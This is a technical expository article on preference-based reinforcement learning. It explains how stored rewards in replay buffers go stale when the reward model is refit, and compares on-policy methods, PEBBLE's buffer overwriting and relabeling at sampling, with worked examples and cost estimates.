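# Relabeling stored experience when the reward model changes in preference-based reinforcement learning

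## Learning from human preferences with stored experience

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model turns many such choices into a numerical reward, which the agent learns to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a programmer to write the reward down in advance, which is hard for many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a formula based on a robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of the agents'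 behaviour.

The term "preference-based reinforcement learning" overlaps with "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider category, which includes corrections, ratings and other feedback as well as comparisons.

The reward model changes throughout training because the training program keeps refitting it to new comparisons. Many agents learn from stored experience, in which each step keeps the reward that an earlier version of the model gave it, so those rewards go out of date.

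### States, rewards and values

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment, for example the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, a single number. The record of one such step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each possible action.

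The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.86 if the agent reaches the reward in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Small rewards still add up to large returns when they continue for long. A reward of 0.4 at every step forever adds up to 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40.

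Q(s,a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values can compare actions without trying them out. It cannot observe these values directly, though, since the return depends on a long future. Most algorithms get round this with a property of the sum above: the return from now equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. So the algorithm can train its estimate of Q(s,a) towards

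y = r + γQ̄(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′, and Q̄ is an existing estimate of the value there. This y is a bootstrapped target. One part of it, r, comes from the transition. The rest is the network's own earlier output, and with γ close to 1 that part is usually much the larger.

### Replay buffers and soft actor-critic

An on-policy algorithm learns only from experience that the current policy has just produced, then discards it. An off-policy algorithm also learns from experience that earlier policies gathered, which it keeps in a replay buffer. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, on-policy training tends to be more stable but needs more data than off-policy training. According to *The Reactor* (2017), the replay buffer dates back to Lin's 1992 work, and the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games, popularised the current line of research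 that relies on it.

Stored transitions can be reused because each one records what the environment did after action a in state s, and that record stays true whichever policy chose the action. Drawing them at random also helps by breaking up the correlation between consecutive steps, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) mentions.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used off-policy algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as motor commands. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), partly to reduce the experience needed for learning, since on-policy methods need new samples for each update. In a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), they used it to teach a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps. They also simplified the algorithm by dropping the separate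 network for state values, and the description here follows that version.

SAC trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q(s,a), and the actor is the policy, which maps a state to a distribution over actions. After every action, SAC adds the new transition to the replay buffer, then draws a random batch from the buffer and makes the following updates.

- For each transition in the batch, SAC computes the target y and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y. The values of s, a, r and s′ come from the buffer. The next action a′ comes from the current actor.
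- SAC adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. No reward enters this step, so rewards influence the actor only through the critic.
- SAC moves the target network a little way towards the critic. The target network is a slowly changing copy of the critic, and it supplies Q̄ in the formula for y.

If the critic computed its own targets, every update to the critic would also change the targets. The target network slows this change. Its weights θ̄ follow the critic's weights θ by the rule θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄, where τ is small. With τ = 0.005, the target network would close half the gap between θ̄ and θ in about 140 updates if θ stayed fixed. SAC trains two critics, each with its own target network, and uses the smaller of their estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate. It also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, called the entropy term,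 which is what "soft" refers to. The formulas here omit this term.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, the reward r comes from a reward model r̂(s,a) rather than from the environment, as it does in the standard setting. People's comparisons are the only evidence about what r̂ should be.

The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. Each item has a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to a score lets the scores take any value, positive or negative. Here the items are segments, short clips of behaviour, and a segment's score R is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to its steps. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is then

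P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points gives the chance that one player defeats the other. The same formula underlies the standard reward models for language models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, with whole answers in place of clips.

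Suppose two segments, A and B, have three steps each. (Real segments are longer. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.) If the reward model gives A's steps rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and B's steps rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are 1.5 and 1.0. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62.

The person prefers B. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss here is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. Had the person chosen A, it would have been −ln 0.62 = 0.47. To reduce the loss, the training program lowers the rewards of the steps in A and raises those in B. It cannot determine from this comparison alone which step of A was at fault, so it relies on the other comparisons in the data. Suppose that after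 refitting on all of them, the steps of A get rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the steps of B get 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are now 0.4 and 1.6, the model gives B a probability of 0.77, and the loss on this pair falls to 0.26.

When a person calls two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues count half a preference for each. They leave out pairs that the person cannot compare. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, and they average the outputs of several reward models trained on different samples of the comparisons.

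Because the reward model is a single network, refitting it on a few hundred clips also changes its output on every other state and action. Comparisons between clips of equal length also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, because adding 0.1 to every step raises both totals by the same amount and changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Without such a correction, a refit could shift all rewards up or down even though nobody's preferences had changed. If the store mixed labels from before and after the shift, some behaviour would look better than other behaviour only because of when it was labeled.

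### The training loop

Put together, the parts form a loop.

1. Acting: the agent follows its current policy, and the program stores each transition with the reward that the current reward model gives it.
2. Asking: the program picks pairs of segments from the agent's experience, and a person compares them.
3. Refitting: the program trains the reward model on all comparisons collected so far.
4. Learning: SAC draws transitions from the replay buffer and updates the critic, the actor and the target network.

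A feedback session consists of asking for preferences and refitting the reward model. Between sessions, the agent continues to act and learn, usually for thousands of steps. Christiano and colleagues ran these parts at the same time in separate processes, whereas *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, describes them as alternating phases. The loop can also use algorithms other than SAC and preferences from sources other than people. For example, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a traffic controller that learns with DQN from a language model's preferences, and its reward model changes during training in the same way.

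Collecting all comparisons first and fitting the reward model only once works poorly when the agent starts from nothing. A new agent moves more or less at random, and as Lee and colleagues point out, clips of random movement give a teacher little to judge. A skilled agent later reaches states that appear in none of the early comparisons, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved results and kept the agent from exploiting such errors, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that later studies confirmed the finding. The reward therefore has to change for the agent to learn the right thing, even though standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward.

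### One transition after a refit

When the agent took the first step of segment A, the reward model gave it 0.8, and the program stored that number with the transition. After the feedback session, the reward model gives the same state and action 0.1. Lee and colleagues use a function that keeps each reward between −1 and 1, and on that scale a drop of 0.7 is about a third of the range.

The state, action and next state in the stored transition are still correct, but the 0.8 is a stale label, meaning a stored reward computed by an earlier reward model. Every time SAC draws this transition, the stale label enters the target y. Lee and colleagues cite such labels as a reason off-policy learning from preferences can be unstable.

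The old reward has also affected the critic. SAC may have sampled the transition many times before the refit, each time updating the critic towards a target that included the 0.8. The same is true of all the transitions that follow it. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the old reward model gave the agent an average of 0.4 per step from s′ onwards, so the target network values s′ at 40. If the new reward model would give 0.1 per step for the same behaviour, the correct value is 10. The table shows the target SAC computes for this transition.

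| Stored reward | Value of the next state | Target y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (old) | 40 (old) | 40.4 |
| 0.1 (new) | 40 (old) | 39.7 |
| 0.8 (old) | 10 (new) | 10.7 |
| 0.1 (new) | 10 (new) | 10.0 |

Correcting the label moves the target by 0.7. The remaining error of 29.7 is old value, meaning the part of the critic's estimates that still reflects an earlier reward model. The target network is a copy of the critic, so it also contains old value, and the actor has learned to prefer actions the critic rated highly. The proportions depend on the example. If the refit had changed only this step's reward, the next state's value would already have been right, and correcting the label would have removed the whole error.

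Replacing the critic without correcting the labels is not enough, because a new critic trained on a buffer full of stale labels would learn the old values again. If the labels are correct, the old values should fade. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy and a fixed reward, repeated updates bring the values to the right answer from any starting point. But the proof assumes exact updates and a finite set of actions, so it does not guarantee the same result for a neural network trained on random batches. However long the old values take to fade in practice, the agent keeps acting and gathering new experience in the meantime.

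Researchers have proposed remedies that act at different points. PEBBLE (2021) and many later methods rescore every stored transition after each refit of the reward model, which corrects the labels at once but changes the critic only through further training. On-policy methods keep no old transitions, so they have no stored labels to correct, although a critic trained alongside the policy can still carry value estimates learned from the old reward. Limiting how fast the reward changes reduces the initial error in both the labels and the critic. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo et al.) selectively resets the Q-function along with the reward model, because the agent can overfit to early feedback. Assessing each remedy requires establishing whether it corrects the stored labels, the critic's weights or both, and, if it corrects only the labels, whether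 further training updates the critic soon enough.

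## The case for learning only from fresh experience

Christiano and colleagues knew that their learned reward would keep changing, so they preferred policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with a changing reward. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the simulated robots, both of which are on-policy. They based this choice on reasoning and did not test it. Their ablation experiments changed six parts of the method, but none of the changes introduced an off-policy algorithm.

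The algorithms that popularised RLHF for language models also learn from recently generated answers and keep no replay buffer, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### How policy-gradient methods avoid stale labels

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. For each action the agent has just taken, the method estimates the advantage A(s,a), which is how much better that action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. It then changes the policy's weights φ in proportion to

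A(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative one less likely.

This formula is only valid on average over actions that the current policy chooses. Once the policy has changed, the old actions are a sample from the wrong distribution, so the algorithm discards them and collects new ones. This also discards their reward labels, although the methods were not designed with changing rewards in mind. In the A2C experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran 16 copies of the game and updated the policy after five steps in each, so each batch held 80 transitions in a run of 50 million steps. If the reward model changed while the agent was collecting a batch, at most those 80 labels were stale, and the algorithm discarded them after one update.

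The policy carries over even after the batch is discarded. An agent that has settled on one behaviour under the old reward may rarely try the behaviour that the new reward favours. Christiano and colleagues saw this risk in TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring. They added a bonus for randomness in the policy, the only setting of either algorithm that they adjusted. On Atari, they also trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the agent began to learn, because they feared the agent might otherwise irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

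### Old value in the baseline

To estimate advantages, these methods usually train a second network, V(s), which predicts the return from state s under the current policy. This network is the baseline. It has learned from earlier rewards, so after a refit it contains old value, just as SAC's critic does. With n observed rewards, the estimated advantage of the first action is

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

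An error in V(s₀) does little harm because it is the same whichever action the agent took, so it adds noise without favouring any action. An error in V(sₙ) is more serious because different actions lead to different states, so it can favour some actions over others. A2C used at most five observed rewards with γ = 0.99, which gives V(s₅) a weight of 0.95.

In the earlier example, the old value of a state is 40 and the correct value is 10. If V is 30 too high in every state, all advantages shift by about −1.5, so the differences between actions don't change. But if one action leads to states where V is still 30 too high and the alternative leads to states where V is already right, the first action looks 28.5 better than it should relative to the alternative. That error is almost as large as the error of 29.7 in SAC's target.

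Using more observed rewards reduces the problem. If the agent collects rewards until the end of an episode, V(sₙ) drops out of the estimate. The TRPO experiments used an intermediate setting, λ = 0.97, which blends estimates of every length and uses about 33 observed rewards on average. Errors in V still enter with a combined weight of about 0.86, but they are spread over many later states and can partly cancel.

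The baseline also trains on fresh rewards, so its errors should fade if it gets enough batches before the next refit of the reward model. In the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues collected batches of 8,000 or 16,000 transitions for an on-policy agent on two walking tasks and held a feedback session every 32,000 steps. At those settings, each reward model would label only two to four batches. Lee and colleagues describe on-policy learning as more robust to a changing reward, but they did not measure how far the baseline lagged.

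### What discarding experience costs

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a later on-policy method that, like TRPO, limits how much each update changes the policy. It trains on each batch for several passes and then discards it, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a major weakness where experience is expensive, as with physical robots. Discarding data matters less in simulation. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, compared with about $36 for 5,000 human judgments at the US minimum wage. PPO is still a common baseline for legged robots because it is simple and works well with many parallel simulations, according to *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026).

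Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that this waste also makes more work for people, because an agent that needs more experience needs supervision for longer. To test this, they reimplemented Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO, called it Preference PPO, and compared it with their own method, which trains SAC on relabeled experience. A scripted teacher answered the queries using each task's true reward, which the agents never saw.

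In the first three tasks, Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, a simulated body has to run or walk. PEBBLE received 1400, 700 or 400 comparisons, and Preference PPO received 2100 or 1400. Over ten runs, PEBBLE with 1400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2100 comparisons. On six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, PEBBLE again matched SAC, and it beat Preference PPO on all six.

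Comparing each method with its own true-reward version is sensible, since it allows for SAC being the faster learner in general. It does not isolate the effect of stored experience, though, because the methods differed in two other ways:

- PEBBLE began with a phase of exploration without any task reward, so that the first clips would show more varied behaviour. When Lee and colleagues gave Preference PPO the same phase, it improved on Quadruped and Walker. PEBBLE can also reuse the transitions from this phase to train its policy, which an on-policy method cannot do.
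- PEBBLE asked about pairs of clips for which the predicted preference was closest to even. Preference PPO asked about pairs on which its several reward models disagreed.

Preference PPO also spread its comparisons over about 30 feedback sessions on these three tasks, while PEBBLE had 10 on Walker and Cheetah and 20 on Quadruped. PEBBLE's relabeling ablation is better evidence about stored experience because it adds relabeling to an otherwise unchanged SAC agent.

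In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues removed some of these differences by giving both methods the exploration phase and the same query selection. They also tuned each method separately for each task. PEBBLE still performed better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) got less uniform results in a later replication, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, which ran both methods as baselines with equal numbers of comparisons and ten random seeds. The table gives each method's return as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. The teacher made no mistakes in these runs.

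| Task | Comparisons | Preference PPO | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

On the two walking tasks, Preference PPO has the higher ratio at both budgets. But if its results are relative to PPO, which learns slowly, a high ratio means only that the agent lost little by learning from preferences. A PEBBLE agent could have a lower ratio and still walk better. Nevertheless, the results of Metcalf and colleagues make it hard to argue that on-policy learning always uses human feedback less efficiently.

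Recent comparisons of SAC and PPO also conflict, even though each uses a fixed reward. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), which trained a two-armed space robot in simulation, SAC succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and PPO in 7.4%. PPO still got stuck with 12.5 times as much training. In *Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026), PPO was steadier and earned more reward than SAC at scheduling solar panel cleaning. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), PPO converged quickly on an industrial compressor, while SAC failed to converge reliably. With gaps this large under a fixed reward, a difference between PEBBLE and Preference PPO on any single task may simply reflect whether SAC or PPO suits that task better.

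Research on preference-based control has nonetheless tended to build on PEBBLE. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, uses PEBBLE as the foundation for every method it compares. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) trains the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model or critic, so it has no stored rewards to correct. Its success rates on five robot-arm tasks were comparable to PEBBLE's.

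### PPO and DQN when the reward reverses

None of these experiments changes the reward in a controlled way. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) did so with PPO and DQN in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved around an endless grid world, where a green item gave a reward of +1 and a red item −1. During each run of two million steps, the researchers swapped these rewards, either abruptly or gradually, at intervals of a million or 100,000 steps. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

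PPO performed close to optimally when the change was gradual over a million steps, but worse when the inversion was abrupt. Abrupt inversions every 100,000 steps were the hardest condition, and gradual ones at that interval were slightly easier.

Stale labels cannot explain much of this deterioration, because PPO discarded its data every 2,048 steps and so replaced all the old labels almost at once. The more likely causes are the policy, which still moved toward items that had become harmful, and the baseline, which still assigned them high value. The robustness of an on-policy method therefore depends on how fast these two networks can adapt when the reward changes.

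The experiments also cast some doubt on the remedy Christiano and colleagues chose for TRPO. When Steinparz and colleagues gave PPO a bonus for randomness, it brought no significant improvement after changes in the reward. A bonus for seeking out experience that the agent's own prediction models had got wrong did help when the reward was abruptly inverted. Their explanation is that the agent already knew how to collect items and only had to find out which ones were now worth collecting, so acting more randomly helped little.

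DQN failed in all four conditions. Its replay buffer held a million transitions, so when the first abrupt inversion came after a million steps, nearly every stored reward involving an item had the wrong sign. After another 100,000 steps, about 90% of the buffer still dated from before the change. With inversions every 100,000 steps, the buffer accumulated opposite rewards for the same item, and these would tend to cancel out in the critic's training.

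Old labels were only part of the problem. DQN explores by sometimes choosing a random action, and by default the share of random actions fell to 5% early in training and stayed there. The agent recovered from the abrupt inversion when Steinparz and colleagues both cut the buffer to 100,000 or 5,000 transitions and restarted exploration at the moment of the change. They point out that this requires knowing when the reward will change, which an agent usually doesn't know. Soft Q-learning, an off-policy method that rewards randomness much as SAC does, also performed worse than PPO.

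These inversions change rewards more drastically than most refits of a reward model, which change some rewards and leave others nearly the same. The DQN agents also could not correct their stored rewards, because they had no access to the new reward function. In preference-based learning, the training program schedules each refit and has access to the new reward model, so it can keep the old transitions and recompute their rewards.

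## The case for relabeling every stored transition

PEBBLE adds one step to an otherwise ordinary SAC training loop. After each refit of the reward model, it recomputes and overwrites every reward in the replay buffer.

### PEBBLE's procedure

PEBBLE starts with untrained networks, an empty replay buffer and no comparisons. It then runs as follows.

1. Exploration: SAC trains the agent on a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, and the program stores all the transitions.
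2. Feedback session: the program picks pairs of segments from the buffer, and the teacher compares them. At the largest budget on Walker-walk, each session has 140 comparisons.
3. Refit: the program trains the reward model, which consists of three networks. The reward is the average of their outputs.
4. Relabeling: for every transition in the buffer, the program computes r̂(s,a) with the refitted reward model and writes it over the stored reward.
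5. Acting: the program scores each new transition with the current reward model and stores it.
6. Learning: SAC updates its networks exactly as it would if the rewards came from the environment.

The agent alternates between acting and learning until the next feedback session, which comes 20,000 steps later on locomotion tasks such as Walker-walk. On the robot-arm tasks, which come from the Meta-world benchmark, the shortest interval between sessions is 2,400 steps. Once the comparisons run out, the reward model stays fixed and the agent continues to act and learn.

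Between sessions, the buffer contains no stale labels, because relabeling gives every old transition a reward from the current model and the program scores every new transition with that same model. The reward model changes only during a refit, and relabeling finishes before SAC draws another batch. If the refit ran in a separate process, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, SAC could draw a batch from a half-relabeled buffer containing rewards from two models.

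In the earlier example, a person preferred segment B to segment A, and refitting the reward model lowered the reward for A's first step from 0.8 to 0.1 and raised the reward for B's from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the agent then performs B again. Without relabeling, the buffer would hold B's first step twice, once with a reward of 0.4 and once with 0.6, while A's first step would still have a reward of 0.8. SAC would keep learning that A's first step is better, even though the reward model now gives B's the higher reward. With relabeling, both copies of B's first step have a reward of 0.6, and A's has 0.1.

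Transitions from the exploration phase are stored with a novelty bonus that is unrelated to the task. The first relabeling also replaces this bonus with a reward from the first fitted model, so the agent can learn the task from movements it made before anyone had judged its behavior.

Relabeling works only if the buffer holds whatever the reward model takes as input. PEBBLE's reward model takes the state and action, which SAC has to store anyway. If the reward model uses camera images while the agent acts on joint angles, the buffer must store the images as well. An uncompressed colour image of 300 by 300 pixels is 270 kilobytes, so a million of them would fill 270 gigabytes. If the reward model also uses earlier steps to score a step, the buffer must keep those steps in their original order.

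### Relabeling at sampling

A program can also store only (s, a, s′) in the buffer and compute the reward with the current model each time it draws a transition. Imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert, used this method before PEBBLE.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The more a step looks like the expert's to the discriminator, the higher its reward. The discriminator has to keep learning as the agent improves, so the reward changes throughout training. GAIL originally used TRPO and discarded its experience after each update. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that 200 recorded expert steps could be enough to learn a good reward, but that the agent might need as many as 25 million steps of its own.

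Discriminator-Actor-Critic replaced TRPO with TD3, an off-policy algorithm that resembles SAC, and reduced the agent's experience by an average factor of ten. After each episode, the program updates the discriminator once for every step in the episode, then updates the agent the same number of times. For each agent update it draws a batch and fills in the rewards with the latest discriminator:

r = ln D(s,a) − ln(1 − D(s,a))

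where D(s,a) is the probability that the step came from the expert. Early in training, the discriminator may give a clumsy step a probability of 0.5, which makes the reward 0. If it later gives the same step a probability of 0.1, the reward becomes −2.2. A buffer with stored rewards would still contain the 0.

A similar method, Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic (SAM), appeared at about the same time. Blondé and Kalousis (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, found that SAM needed ten to a hundred times less interaction with the environment than GAIL. It is less clear whether the original SAM relabeled transitions at sampling, because its pseudocode attaches a reward to each transition when the agent collects it, but the formulas for the critic's targets use the current reward network. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All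 You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, later explicitly state that SAM stores transitions without rewards and computes the rewards with the most recent network.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, relabeled transitions as they sampled them, using a reward model learned from human preferences. They trained a DQN-based agent on nine Atari games, using comparisons of clips and, in most experiments, recordings of expert play. The buffer stored observations and actions but no rewards, so the reward model scored each batch when it was drawn. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps, then trained on 6,250 batches of comparisons. This cycle repeated 500 times.

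Storing rewards would have caused particular trouble in this setup because the program never deleted the expert's transitions. In the game Q\*bert, 75,472 of them stayed in the buffer for all 50 million steps of training, so a reward stored at the start would have been hundreds of refits out of date by the end. The reward also changed between rounds of human labeling, because annotators labeled clips only about once every 12 cycles but the reward model trained further on the existing comparisons after every cycle.

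In the same experiments, relabeling extended a small amount of feedback to a much larger store of experience. The largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, each of two 25-step clips, so people or simulated teachers judged at most 340,000 steps out of 50 million. Every refit changed the rewards of up to a million transitions in the buffer, nearly all of which no one had looked at. A refit can therefore improve or damage the rewards throughout the buffer at once. The next refit can repair any damage because the buffer still holds the states and actions.

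### PEBBLE's claim to be first

Ibarz and colleagues combined preferences, a replay buffer and up-to-date rewards three years before PEBBLE did. One of their setups used no expert recordings, so like PEBBLE it learned from preferences alone. Lee, Smith and Abbeel presented PEBBLE as the first demonstration that off-policy learning and unsupervised exploration can make learning from human feedback much more efficient.

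However, their results do not establish that reusing experience is more efficient. The table lists their scores without expert recordings alongside those of Christiano and colleagues' on-policy agent, with nearly the same number of preference comparisons for each.

| Game | DQN-based agent, 3,400 comparisons | On-policy agent, 3,300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 20 |
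| Enduro | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 800 |

The off-policy agent did better on three games, and on Enduro it played well while the other agent didn't score at all. But both agents trained for 50 million steps, so the comparison can't be used to determine whether the replay buffer reduced the amount of experience needed. The learning algorithms and reward models also differed in several other ways.

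PEBBLE was therefore not the first off-policy method to keep its rewards current while learning from preferences. It has a stronger claim to novelty for its exploration phase and for its efficiency, where it reported results on simulated robot tasks that Ibarz and colleagues had not attempted. PEBBLE also relabeled differently, writing new rewards into the buffer once per session instead of computing them each time transitions were sampled.

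### When the two forms give the same labels

Let r̂ₖ be the reward model after feedback session k. PEBBLE writes r̂ₖ(s,a) into the buffer for each stored transition, and SAC reads that value whenever it draws the transition. Relabeling at sampling instead computes r̂ₖ(s,a) when SAC draws the transition. Both methods give the same reward until the next session, so SAC makes the same updates if it draws the same batches.

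This assumes that the reward model always gives the same output for the same input. To prevent overfitting, Ibarz and colleagues trained theirs with noise added to the images and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If a program left both on while scoring, relabeling at sampling would give the same transition a slightly different reward each time it was drawn, while relabeling the buffer would store one noisy reward until the next session. The program has to turn both off before it computes rewards for the agent.

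Computing rewards at sampling and overwriting the buffer can give different rewards when the reward model keeps changing while the agent learns. Blondé and colleagues describe SAM as alternating between training the discriminator and training the agent, so the reward may differ from one round of agent updates to the next. Rewards computed at sampling always come from the latest version. To match this by overwriting the buffer, the program would have to rescore every stored transition after each change. If it did so only once every 1,000 changes, the stored labels would be 500 versions old on average.

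Discriminator-Actor-Critic falls between SAM and PEBBLE. Its discriminator changes many times after each episode, then stays fixed for a whole block of agent updates. Overwriting the buffer once at the start of each block would produce the same labels as labeling each batch when it is drawn, but it would take more computation. With episodes of 1,000 steps and batches of 100, the agent draws only 100,000 transitions in a block, while the buffer may contain a million.

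Blondé and colleagues explain that the critic has to adapt quickly early in training because the reward changes fast, but it should not learn from obsolete rewards. Recomputing the reward each time a transition is sampled keeps obsolete rewards out of the critic's updates. The critic still has to adapt to changing rewards, as it does in PEBBLE whenever a refit changes them sharply.

### What each form costs

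Overwriting the buffer means scoring every stored transition once per session, which takes N scorings for a buffer of N transitions. Relabeling at sampling means scoring each transition every time it is drawn. With batches of B transitions, K environment steps between sessions and u gradient steps per environment step, that takes B × K × u scorings per session.

PEBBLE's batches contain 1,024 transitions on the locomotion tasks and 512 on Meta-world. The table assumes a full buffer of one million transitions and, for PEBBLE, one gradient step per environment step. The Atari row uses the settings of Ibarz and colleagues, who drew a batch of 32 every four steps.

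| Setting | Steps between refits | Scorings to overwrite a full buffer | Scorings at sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, locomotion | 20,000 | 1 million | 20.5 million |
| PEBBLE, shortest Meta-world schedule | 2,400 | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.8 million |

PEBBLE uses three reward networks, so scoring a transition once takes three network evaluations. On the locomotion tasks, overwriting takes 3 million evaluations per session and sampling takes 61.4 million. On the shortest Meta-world schedule, overwriting takes 3 million and sampling takes 3.7 million. Using three networks triples both counts, so the ratio between them is the same as it would be with one network.

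Overwriting takes less computation than relabeling each batch as it is drawn once the agent draws more transitions between sessions than the buffer contains. For a full buffer, that happens after 977 steps with batches of 1,024 and after 1,953 steps with batches of 512. PEBBLE's intervals between sessions are all longer than that. More gradient steps per environment step would increase the advantage of overwriting.

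Assuming a full buffer also overstates the work PEBBLE does. With ten feedback sessions 20,000 steps apart, feedback on Walker-walk ends after about 200,000 steps, when the buffer is a fifth full. The ten relabelings take about a million scorings in total. Relabeling at sampling would take about 205 million over the same period and would keep rescoring transitions after the last session, even though their rewards could no longer change. A program could avoid this extra rescoring by saving the rewards once the reward model is final.

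For each batch, SAC already runs five networks and trains three of them, so scoring the batch with three small reward networks adds a modest amount of work. The extra computation matters more when the reward model is a large network that processes images. Overwriting also interrupts training while the program works through the buffer, whereas relabeling each batch as it is sampled spreads the work evenly. For a method like PEBBLE, with small networks and long intervals between reward model updates, either form is practical and overwriting takes less computation.

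### Places where old rewards can remain

A program can relabel every transition and still train on old rewards if it has stored them in some other form. One example is the multi-step return. Some off-policy algorithms add up several rewards in the critic's target, as A2C does in its advantage estimates:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̄(sₙ,aₙ)

Multi-step returns pass reward information back through time more quickly. Blondé and Kalousis found that using them made SAM more efficient and more stable. To save work, a program may compute the sum of the n rewards once and store it with the first transition. After the reward model is refit, every term in that sum is out of date, and rescoring the first state and action corrects only r₀.

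Segment A's three rewards were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 before the refit and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the correct three-step sum falls from 1.49 to 0.40. If the program updates only the first reward, the sum is 0.79, so more than a third of the error from the old rewards remains. To avoid this, the program has to keep the intermediate states and actions and compute all n rewards with the current model, as Blondé and colleagues do in SAM.

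With n-step returns, a program that relabels at sampling needs n scorings per draw. Ibarz and colleagues combined one-step and three-step returns, which needs three rewards per draw and raises their total from 0.8 million scorings per refit to 2.4 million. Overwriting the buffer still takes one million, because the program scores each transition once and can reuse the stored reward in any return that includes it.

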